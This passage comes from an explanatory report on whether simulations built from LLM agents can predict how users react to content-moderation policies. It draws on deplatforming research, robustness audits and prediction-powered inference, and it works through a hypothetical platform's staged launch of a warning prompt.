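| r/fatpeoplehate: stopped posting | 21.2% | 10.5% | 10.7 points |
| r/fatpeoplehate: deleted account | 12.0% | 11.2% | 0.8 points |
| r/CoonTown: stopped posting | 19.3% | 15.7% | 3.6 points |
| r/CoonTown: deleted account | 21.3% | 13.4% | 7.9 points |

Comparison with the matched users suggests that about half of the r/fatpeoplehate members who stopped posting, and four fifths of those from r/CoonTown, would have stopped anyway. Members who stayed on Reddit used at least 80% fewer of the hate words on the researchers' hand-checked list, and use of these words did not rise significantly in the communities they moved to. Some members founded replacement communities, but within weeks these had died out or Reddit had closed them too.

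Reddit closed about 2,000 more communities in June 2020. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed 16,540 regular members of 15 of them and found that 15.6% wrote nothing on Reddit in the next seven months. The study had no comparison group, so this figure includes ordinary turnover. In 14 of the 15 communities, the people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed, so departures alone would have made the membership look less toxic.

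People who leave a platform may continue elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that moved from Reddit to websites of their own. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Its daily posts fell by 55%, active users by 65% and newcomers by 30% from their averages before the move.

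Posts per remaining user rose because the community had kept its most active members, not because the ban had energised them. The researchers found 8,651 people with the same username on both sites. These people had already been unusually active on Reddit, and after the move their posting fell to 57% of its former level on average (a geometric mean, 2^−0.81). However, among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that were toxic jumped by 42% of its earlier average.

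*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) finds that people banned from Twitter were more active on Gettr, an alternative to Twitter, and stayed there longer than similar Gettr users who still had their Twitter accounts. According to *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023), people who moved from Reddit to Voat generally posted less, but the busiest 1% of one conspiracy community posted more. People can also use mainstream and fringe sites at the same time, and *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) describes them bringing antisocial behaviour back to Reddit.

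To show any of this, a simulated user would need somewhere else to go, and the appeal of that place would have to depend on who else goes. The moderators of r/The_Donald had opened their backup site months earlier and advertised it at the top of the forum. Agents would therefore need contact with others who face the same sanction. They would also need something to lose by leaving, such as followers or a good reputation.

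The simulators described so far include few of these reactions. In COSMOS, a banned agent stops participating, and no agent can choose to leave. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, agents disappear because the software removes those that have been inactive longest, not by choice. The agents of Li and colleagues cannot leave either. A simulation could include a second site, though. The COSMOS paper, *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, cites a 2024 agent-based model by Murdock and colleagues that covers moderation across several platforms.

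### Changing the wording

Some users keep posting the same kind of content in words the platform has not yet restricted. In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, when Instagram blocked searches for some terms and attached advisories to others. Users adopted variants of the restricted terms. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports that the variants left more content to find, and that posts using them discussed self-harm and isolation more often than the wider community's posts. The restrictions may not have caused that difference, since the most committed members may also have been the first to change their terms.

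A policy can also appear to reduce abuse when users have only changed their wording. Suppose Quayside's users write 500 insults a week and its classifier catches 80% of them, or 400. If users learn what the classifier misses and its detection rate falls to 60%, Quayside will record 300 insults, an apparent drop of 25%, even though users still write 500. The Reddit figures have a similar weakness because Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted words typical of the two closed communities, so their count would miss any new vocabulary that former members adopted.

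An agent that adapts in this way needs feedback on which posts the platform caught, a memory of earlier attempts, a reason to keep trying and contact with others who have tried. In COSMOS, agents receive warnings but remember only the latest one. At least one published simulation studies this reaction. *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025) sets participant agents against a supervising agent and tracks how the participants' language changes. The paper argues that existing text is not enough because relying on it can prevent new strategies from emerging, which is close to Lucas's point. Such a simulation can show that a rule encourages evasion, but how quickly real users would find a way round it depends on how motivated they are and whom they talk to.

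### Judging the rule, appealing and reporting others

People also react to whether they think a rule is fair. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) recounts a study by Fan and Zhang in which users considered juries of fellow users more procedurally just than platforms' current process. Procedural justice is the fairness of how a decision is made, whatever the outcome. Who makes the decision matters too. In *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, Bernard (2025) reports several studies in which people trusted automated moderation less than human moderation. Matthew Katsaros, lead author of the Twitter study, and colleagues found that language models could build trust by explaining decisions, but not by making them. Their participants were only playing the role of users whose posts had been removed, so they had little reason to be angry.

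Quayside's warning is automated, and some people will get it for harmless replies, as happened on Twitter. A simulated user can't feel insulted by a mistaken warning. Tessa, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Trial-and-Error*, note that some people see removals as censorship, especially without an explanation, and may then post less or move to a more tolerant site.

Some users may become more hostile. After Reddit closed communities in 2020, the toxicity of members who stayed on the site fell by 6.6% on average, but 5% of users became more than 70% more toxic than before. Cima and colleagues call these users resentful. Some of them may be, but the researchers did not ask them. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many users' scores would have risen that much anyway.

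Appeals matter to a platform because somebody has to read them. Suppose Quayside suspends 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. If 40% of the wrongly suspended and 10% of the rightly suspended appeal, Quayside will receive 200 + 950 = 1,150 appeals, and only 17% of them will be justified. If 30% of the rightly suspended appeal instead, the total rises to 3,050. Quayside can't tell from the classifier's error rate which total to expect.

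To react in these ways, agents would need ways to report and appeal, a reputation that a sanction can damage, and knowledge of how the platform has treated others. None of the moderation simulators described here tests a working appeals process. In the closest published work, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery, propose laws, vote on them and can exile one another. These agents have something at stake and a say in the rules, but they are not users objecting to a company's decision about them.

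### Learning norms and getting used to a notice

Some reactions take months to appear. Tessa and colleagues analysed nearly the same Reddit members as Cima and colleagues and found that 14.9% stopped posting immediately after the closures, while 26.9% were silent from the fifth to the seventh month. About 45% of those silent members had therefore posted at least once after the closures before they stopped. Some of them would have left even without the closures, but a short test would have counted them all as staying.

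Other effects fade over time. Toxicity jumped when r/The_Donald moved to its new site, but the trend then turned downward. At the estimated rate of 0.006 percentage points a day, the 0.9-point increase would disappear after about 150 days, longer than the 120 days the study observed. On Twitter, people cancelled fewer replies with each additional prompt they received.

If a policy's effect fades, a short test will overstate its long-term benefit. Suppose Quayside's warning reduces insults by 10% at first and the effect halves every eight weeks. The average reduction is then 7.8% over six weeks but only 2.2% over a year. The effect of norms can instead grow over time, as people see what others get away with. *But Can You Draw It Live?* cites research on livestreams, where moderators repeat the rules in the chat and explain on the spot why something is inappropriate. This taught members the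 community's norms, presumably including those who had done nothing wrong.

An agent without lasting memory can show neither pattern, because it would respond to its fiftieth warning as if it were the first. Memory is one of the easier things to add. Shirani and Bayati restore what an agent knew when it starts a new session so that it doesn't lose track of its situation. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) describes an earlier system, CRSEC, in which norms spread among simulated agents and reduced conflict. But a record of 50 warnings does not by itself make an agent respond less to them. Whether the fiftieth has less effect depends on how the model continues a prompt that mentions the other 49, and nothing ties that to the rate at which people stop noticing a repeated message.

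### How far better agents can close the gap

Defenders of simulation can reply that builders are free to add all these options. Short A/B tests, the usual alternative, also miss slow reactions. Twitter's trial lasted six weeks, and a test on a random half of users would be unlikely to make a whole community leave. A simulation can also cover a year of platform time in less than a year.

People in an A/B test can already quit, complain or change their wording, even if nobody planned to measure those reactions, and Quayside can extend the test by withholding the warning from a small random group for a year. Running a simulation longer only repeats the same assumptions. If agents ignore 2% too few warnings each week, a 52-week run gives that error more time to spread through their conversations.

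The first point is also true, within limits. The fishery simulation shows that builders can give agents stakes, memory and the power to exile others. Self-government raised the survival rate of the whole community by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but not when there were too few to keep everyone alive. Agents were also much less inclined to exile others if the community started with reserves. People might plausibly behave the same way. However, the agents' willingness to sacrifice a peer or themselves also depended on a single sentence of framing. If one sentence has the same influence on whether Quayside's agents leave, the simulated departure rate will reflect how the builder described the other site.

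Agents given something to lose may not value it as people do. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that language-model agents are less averse to losses than people and discount future rewards more heavily. Both tendencies would make the threat of a later suspension less effective on agents than on people. Models also tend to follow instructions, which makes agents more compliant, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

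| Reaction | What builders can add | What has to come from people |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | A second site, and friends who may move there | How many leave, which ones and how soon |
| Rewording | Feedback on what the classifier caught | How fast new wording spreads |
| Appealing and reporting | The buttons, and news of other people's penalties | How often people use them, honestly or not |
| Learning and habituation | A lasting memory | How fast an effect grows or fades |

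A short simulation can still help find flaws in a policy. If it includes a report button, it could reveal that three agents can get a fourth suspended, and Quayside could fix that flaw without knowing how many people would exploit it.

The numbers on the right are difficult but possible to obtain. Tessa and colleagues trained conventional statistical models on Reddit members' activity before the 2020 closures to predict who would stop posting immediately afterward. The best model was right about 91% of the time, compared with 85% for always predicting that a member would stay. Another model performed nearly as well. It identified 72% of the members who left, and 63% of those it flagged did leave. Quayside could use such a model to determine which agents leave, and use the language model only to generate what the agents write.

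To predict which users will leave, a simulation would first need records of a comparable intervention, and results from one community may not carry over to another. When Tessa and colleagues trained a model on 14 of the closed communities and tested it on the fifteenth, its F1 score for leavers ranged from 0 to 0.85. F1 combines the share of leavers the model found with the share of its flags that were correct.

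## Deciding how much a simulated pilot may count

A simulator only produces a prediction, even if its agents can leave, appeal and get used to a notice. Quayside must decide how much to let that prediction influence the launch of its warning. A sensible procedure has six steps, and the simulation can fail at any of them. The figures for Quayside are again invented.

### State the decision and the costly error

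The first step is to specify the decision, because the same simulation can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Quayside is deciding whether to show the warning to everyone. Of every 10,000 replies, 500 are insults. The classifier flags 400 of these, along with 21 harmless replies (5% of all flags, the same share as on Twitter). If Quayside will accept one interrupted harmless reply for each insult prevented, the warning must prevent at least 21 insults per 10,000 replies, or about 4% of all insults.

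Launching a warning that prevents too little is a worse error than rejecting a useful one, since Quayside can try another wording after a rejection. Simulations often overstate effects, which makes the worse error more likely.

How much a simulated pilot may count also depends on whether its agents suit the question. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half had checked whether agents' behaviour varied enough. Most of those that did check found less variation than among people. When agents vary less than people, Wu and colleagues would limit claims to qualitative patterns in the group, such as whether quarrels end sooner with the warning. Under that limit, a pilot could not be used to judge whether a 4% threshold had been met.

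If Quayside's managers would launch the warning whether the simulation showed a fall of 2% or 20%, the pilot fails this step, and they have no reason to pay for it.

### Fix the analysis in advance

Simulated runs are cheap, so Quayside may be tempted to keep adjusting the set-up until the result looks right. If the warning did nothing and Quayside tried 20 independent set-ups, it would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one significant effect at the 5% level. Before the first run that counts, Quayside should write down the model, the prompts, the number of runs, the outcome it will measure and how it will handle badly formatted output.

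A platform should also judge a simulated result by the size of the effect, not by its statistical significance. With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes significant. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites replications by Cui and colleagues in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Both figures are the highest among several models, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. Still, at rates like these, significance in a simulation would hardly help to tell a warning that works from one that doesn't.

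The usual sign of failure at this step is a write-up that presents version 14 and leaves out the other 13.

### Run a robustness audit

Quayside could reasonably have chosen many other versions of its simulator. A robustness audit repeats the simulation across models, prompts and settings to see whether the conclusion holds. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that no claim should be stronger than the audit behind it. They call for the least auditing of simulations that only suggest ideas, more for those meant to explain why something happens, and the most for those that evaluate policies, including moderation policies.

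Their main evidence comes from two agents playing ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperation game described earlier. Both agents received the same profile of a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff. In the expanded study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye and colleagues report that agents running on GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time when the profile was a plain paragraph and 23% of the time when it was a descriptive list. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions of the profile, in percentage points.

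| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the profile | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Description of the game | 19 | 3 | 9 (not significant) | 9 |
| Format of the game's history | 6 | 3 (not significant) | 14 (not significant) | 1 (not significant) |

This game may be an extreme case, because one defection provokes another. When GPT-5.2 played against opponents that followed fixed rules, the same change of format shifted cooperation by only 27 points on average. Playing against another agent also enlarged the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it slightly for DeepSeek. Insults similarly provoke more insults, so Quayside can't assume that small differences between prompts will average out.

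A superficial check can also miss a change in the agents' behavior. Ye and colleagues rewrote the profiles in their simulated social network from bullet points into prose. GPT-5.2's agents still chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but directed it at the same target only 55% of the time. PolicySim's test of its agents compared only types of action, so it would have missed this change.

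Audits of the same model can produce different results. In the earlier of the two papers, the number of recommended posts affected GPT-5.2's network, but the agents' activity rate did not. In the later paper, the activity rate affected the network, but the number of recommended posts did not. Quayside therefore needs to audit its own simulator and can't rely on a published list of harmless settings.

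Testing every combination of four models, three profile formats, three memory lengths and two positions for the warning in the prompt takes 72 versions, or 4,320 runs with 30 pairs of runs for each version. Varying one setting at a time takes only nine versions and 540 runs, but it would miss cases like the one in the table, where the effect of the format depends on the model. A reasonable compromise is to test all 12 combinations of model and format and vary the other two settings separately, which takes 15 versions and 900 runs.

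Ye and colleagues sort the results of an audit into four classes. They separate settings that represent a real difference between social situations from settings that are only implementation details.

| Class | What Quayside might find | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Insults fall by at least 4% in every version | The result merits a test on people |
| Scope-limited | They fall only where most users know each other | The claim covers such communities only |
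| Implementation-sensitive | The fall disappears when profiles are lists | Nothing about the warning |
| Inconclusive | Results vary too much from run to run | Nothing until there are more runs |

Ye and colleagues also respond to the objection that every research method is sensitive to small choices, saying that other fields have developed routines for dealing with this. They answer concerns about cost by arguing that weaker claims need smaller audits. A harder objection is that language-model agents are not people, so their behaviour should only suggest hypotheses, however stable it is. Ye and colleagues partly accept this, since they rank even audited simulations below evidence from people.

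An audit can rule out a simulation, but one that passes may still be wrong. Suppose the warning reduces insults by 11 to 24% in all 15 of Quayside's versions. The result passes, but all the models were trained to follow instructions, so they may all respond to a polite request more strongly than people would.

### Predict a human trial before seeing its result

Researchers disagree about how far they can eventually trust simulations without new human data. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) take the more favourable view. They name five problems: too little diversity, bias against particular groups, sycophancy, mechanisms unlike those of human minds, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They consider all five tractable, partly because most studies have used only a few of the available ways to improve accuracy. They think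 simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false ones, and might later replace whole studies, including tests of policies too large to try on people.

Simulated participants have produced some impressive results. In one study, agents built from interviews with 1,052 Americans predicted those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Across the survey experiments collected by Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the real effects after adjustment for measurement error, but forecasts by ordinary people recruited online reached 0.84. Anthis and colleagues point out that nobody reported how well GPT-4 predicted the effects that people found hard to predict, which are the ones a simulation would be most useful for.

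Hullman and colleagues argue that a good match in one setting does not justify trust in another. They set two conditions for using simulated answers in place of human ones. The test material must not be in the model's training data, and the model's errors must be unrelated to what the researcher is comparing. They remark that a researcher who could be sure the second condition held would no longer need the simulation. High accuracy does not guarantee that condition. They cite an analysis by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate but produced estimates that were off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

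The two positions are close on Quayside's present decision. Both would let it use a simulation to prepare a trial. But approving a launch based on a simulation's results goes beyond exploring possibilities, and for that use Hullman and colleagues accept only simulations that researchers have corrected with human data. Anthis and colleagues propose a good test, in which researchers register a simulation's predictions before collecting human data, ideally alongside forecasts by human experts. As of 2025, they had not seen anyone do this.

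Quayside could run such a test on 2,000 users chosen at random from those who agreed some months ago to occasional experiments. Each user would get the warning the next time the classifier flagged one of their replies, and Quayside would record whether they canceled the reply. Before the test, it would file three predictions and decide that an error of more than 5 percentage points would count as a failure.

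| Source of the prediction | Predicted cancellations | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 32% | 12% | 20 points |
| Quayside's moderators | 15% | 12% | 3 points |
| Twitter's published figure | 9% | 12% | 3 points |

The simulation has failed, even though it passed the audit. Its agents may also have matched Quayside's logs from before the warning, but Li and Ji showed that this kind of realism is a poor guide to effects. Quayside could now rewrite the prompt until 12% of the agents cancel, but this would only fit the simulation to a known result. The revised version would still have to predict the result of another trial.

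Quayside also needed the other two forecasts to tell whether a good prediction from the simulation was worth the effort. If the simulation had come within 3 points, it would still have done no better than simply using the result reported in Twitter's paper.

### Correct the estimate with human data

A simulation that gets the level wrong can still contain some information. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses this information without carrying the simulation's bias into the results. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometrics, describes simulated subjects used this way as amplifying human subjects instead of fully replacing them.

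Quayside needs the answers of n people, a simulated answer for each of the same people, and simulated answers for a much larger number N of other users from the same population. The estimate of the average is

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ − λ [ (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ) − (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) ],

where Yᵢ is what person i did, f(Xᵢ) is what that person's simulated counterpart did, and f(X̃ⱼ) is what simulated user j in the larger group did. The weight λ determines how much the simulation counts.

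The first term is the ordinary human average. The bracket shows whether the people in the trial happened to be unusual, as far as the simulation can tell. Suppose that 12% of the 2,000 people cancelled, compared with 30% of their simulated counterparts and 32% of 100,000 other simulated users. The people in the trial were apparently a little less inclined to cancel than users in general. With λ = 0.14, the estimate becomes

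12 − 0.14 × (30 − 32) = 12.3%.

The agents' excessive willingness to cancel hardly matters, because it raises both averages in the bracket and disappears in the subtraction.

The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation between what people do and what their simulated counterparts do. If N is very large, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2λrσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²)/n,

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers. This is smallest when λ = rσ_Y/σ_f, and it then equals σ_Y²(1 − r²)/n. With the best weight, n people are therefore worth about

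n/(1 − r²)

people without a simulation.

| Correlation r | What 2,000 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 2,083 |
| 0.5 | 2,667 |
| 0.7 | 3,922 |

A correlation of 0.2, about the average for digital twins, adds the equivalent of 83 people. In Quayside's trial, it would reduce the margin of error from 1.42 to 1.40 percentage points.

Gains in practice have been similarly modest. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats human subjects as the gold standard and model predictions as potentially informative observations. According to Hullman and colleagues, the study combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which raised the effective size of the human sample to at most 11,275. By the formula, adjusted for the limited number of simulated decisions, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Better models may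 raise such correlations, but no model can predict all the variation in people's answers, because the same person often answers the same question differently on another day.

A badly chosen weight can make the estimate less precise than one from human data alone. With λ = 1, r = 0.2 and equally variable human and simulated answers, the variance grows by 60%, and Quayside's 2,000 people would give only as much precision as 1,250 people without the simulation. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to tune λ to the data, so that with a reasonably large sample the estimate is no worse than one from human data alone. If the simulation is useless, the tuned λ is about zero and Quayside loses only the cost of running it.

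To estimate a policy effect, Quayside can apply the same idea to people with and without the warning and compare the results. The free software *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers seven estimators for such experiments and helps researchers divide a budget between people and predictions. For studies with several questions, *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using earlier comparisons of human and simulated answers to predict which questions will be hardest to correct. Quayside could then assign more people to those questions before it has any answers to them.

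### Why correction cannot repair an unrealistic trial

The correction makes the estimate agree, on average, with whatever the human sample measures. If that sample comes from an artificial setting, the estimate describes behaviour in that setting.

Suppose Quayside had used a mock platform, where 20% of 2,000 participants cancelled because they felt watched, but the true figure on the live site was 12%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 18.2% to 21.8%. A simulation that correlated at 0.7 with the participants' behaviour would narrow it to between 18.7% and 21.3%. Quayside would be more confident in the wrong answer, because the formula uses no data from the live site.

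Weighting can correct for some differences between the people in a trial and the platform's users, such as age, if the platform knows the true proportions. But it can't make up for the absence of real anger when the participants were never in a real quarrel. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe a trade-off in platforms' own experiments, which are realistic partly because users don't know they are taking part, but are hard to reconcile with informed consent for the same reason. Asking for consent months in advance, as Quayside did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people who agree to experiments may be more cooperative than other users.

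This step fails if the human data come from the wrong setting or if the correction makes no useful difference. Hullman and colleagues raise the second possibility because researchers with enough human data to estimate a model's errors reliably may be just as happy to use those data alone.

### How much human data a model replaces

A related measure helps Quayside decide whether to use a language model at all. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, define a model's equivalent sample size as the smallest amount of human data with which a conventional algorithm predicts at least as well as the language model does. If e_N is the algorithm's expected error after training on N people and e_LLM is the language model's error, the equivalent sample size is

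N* = min{N : e_N ≤ e_LLM}.

To estimate how many observations a language model is worth, researchers train an algorithm on separate blocks of data of a given size, test it on the remaining people, and repeat this with larger blocks until it predicts as well as the language model. They did this with an American household survey, using open models with documented training cutoffs. The language model was worth only about 20 observations for predicting hourly wages, but about 600 for predicting whether somebody owned a home.

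The measure depends on the prompt and on the algorithm used for comparison, and it concerns individuals rather than totals. It differs from the n/(1 − r²) rule, which gives the value of a human sample after a simulation has been added to it. For Quayside, the measure is mainly useful for showing when a simulation is unnecessary. The platform has millions of records of who answers an insult with an insult, so a model worth 600 observations would add little to a forecast of that behavior. Those 600 observations would be valuable for predicting how people react to a warning the platform has never shown, because it has no records of such reactions. But Quayside would have to collect human reactions to find out whether the model is worth that many observations.

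### Launch in stages

The trial measured one reaction to one warning. It could not show whether people would write another insult a minute later, get used to the warning or leave the site. Answering those questions would require a longer trial with more users.

The number of offensive replies per person varied so much in the Twitter trial that an experiment would need about 66,000 users for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of the size Twitter found. Correcting the estimate with a simulation whose results correlate at 0.2 with real users' outcomes would lower this only to about 63,500.

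Quayside, which has two million users, might first show the warning to 20,000 of them for a week. That is too few to measure the effect on insults but enough to notice a technical fault or a flood of complaints. It could then enrol 200,000 users for six weeks and show the warning to a random half. If it then adopts the warning, it could withhold it from a random 2% of users for a year to see whether the effect fades. Before each stage, it should write down what would make it stop, such as a drop of more than 1% in harmless replies.

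Suppose that in the second stage, users with the warning send 7% fewer insulting replies. If insults vary between users as they did on Twitter, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.4% to 9.6%. The whole interval is above the 4% that Quayside required, so Quayside launches the warning. Because of interference, the effect of a full launch may be somewhat larger than the test measured.

If the interval had run from 1% to 9%, the stage would have been inconclusive, and Quayside would have had to extend it. A launch also fails as a test if the platform moves to the next stage on a fixed date regardless of the results.

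The approval did not rely on the simulated reduction of 11 to 24%, which was too high. The simulation was still useful. It exposed a fault that displayed the warning twice after an edit, and it helped Quayside discard two wordings that made the agents more hostile. Neither use required the agents' reactions to match people's in size.

### What each use requires

Ranking options is harder to classify than finding faults or approving a launch. Because simulations exaggerate effects, some researchers suggest using them only to compare options. Hullman and colleagues warn that such a ranking will be coarser than it looks. They cite a set of simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues that got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects and erred only on smaller ones. The effects of alternative wordings of a warning probably also differ only slightly, so a simulation may identify a terrible wording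 but not reliably pick the better of two good ones.

| Use of the simulation | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Finding bugs | The fault occurs again when an engineer repeats the steps on the platform's own code |
| Drafting messages | Moderators and a few users read the drafts and find them clear and inoffensive |
| Ranking options | The order survives the audit, and earlier rankings agreed with tests on people; people test the finalists |
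| Estimating the size of an effect | Predictions filed in advance came close in several trials of similar policies; human data from the live site correct the new estimate |
| Approving a launch | A randomised, staged trial on real users meets a threshold set beforehand; the simulation only helps to design it |

Screening ideas this way carries a less obvious risk. Hullman and colleagues worry that researchers will drift towards questions that language models handle well and believe they have explored everything. A platform could likewise keep testing warnings, because an agent can respond to them, and neglect policies such as training volunteer moderators, whose effects would be much harder to simulate.

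### Legal duties before launch

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, places special duties on platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large online platforms". Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to freedom of expression, elections and the protection of minors. The assessment must consider how the platform's moderation system influences these risks.

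Under Article 35, the platform must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. It must keep the documents supporting its assessment for at least three years and show them to regulators on request. Independent auditors check every year whether it has met these duties.

The Act does not mention simulated users. It neither requires nor forbids simulated pilots, and it sets no standard for how closely they must match human behaviour. The nearest guidance is in Recital 90, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which platforms should base their assessments on the best available information and scientific insights, and test their assumptions with the groups most affected. A simulated pilot could reasonably form part of the file, along with its audit and its record of past predictions. But on a natural reading of the recital, a platform that uses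 agents to imitate teenagers should still consult real teenagers.

Quayside, with two million users, is far below the threshold, and even a very large platform might argue that a polite warning has no critical impact. It would have to assess a riskier change, such as automatic suspensions, before deploying it, but the Act does not define "deploying", so it is unclear whether a trial on 1% of users counts. A cautious platform would therefore complete its assessment before any real user encounters the change, when its only evidence about that change may come from simulations, surveys and mock platforms.
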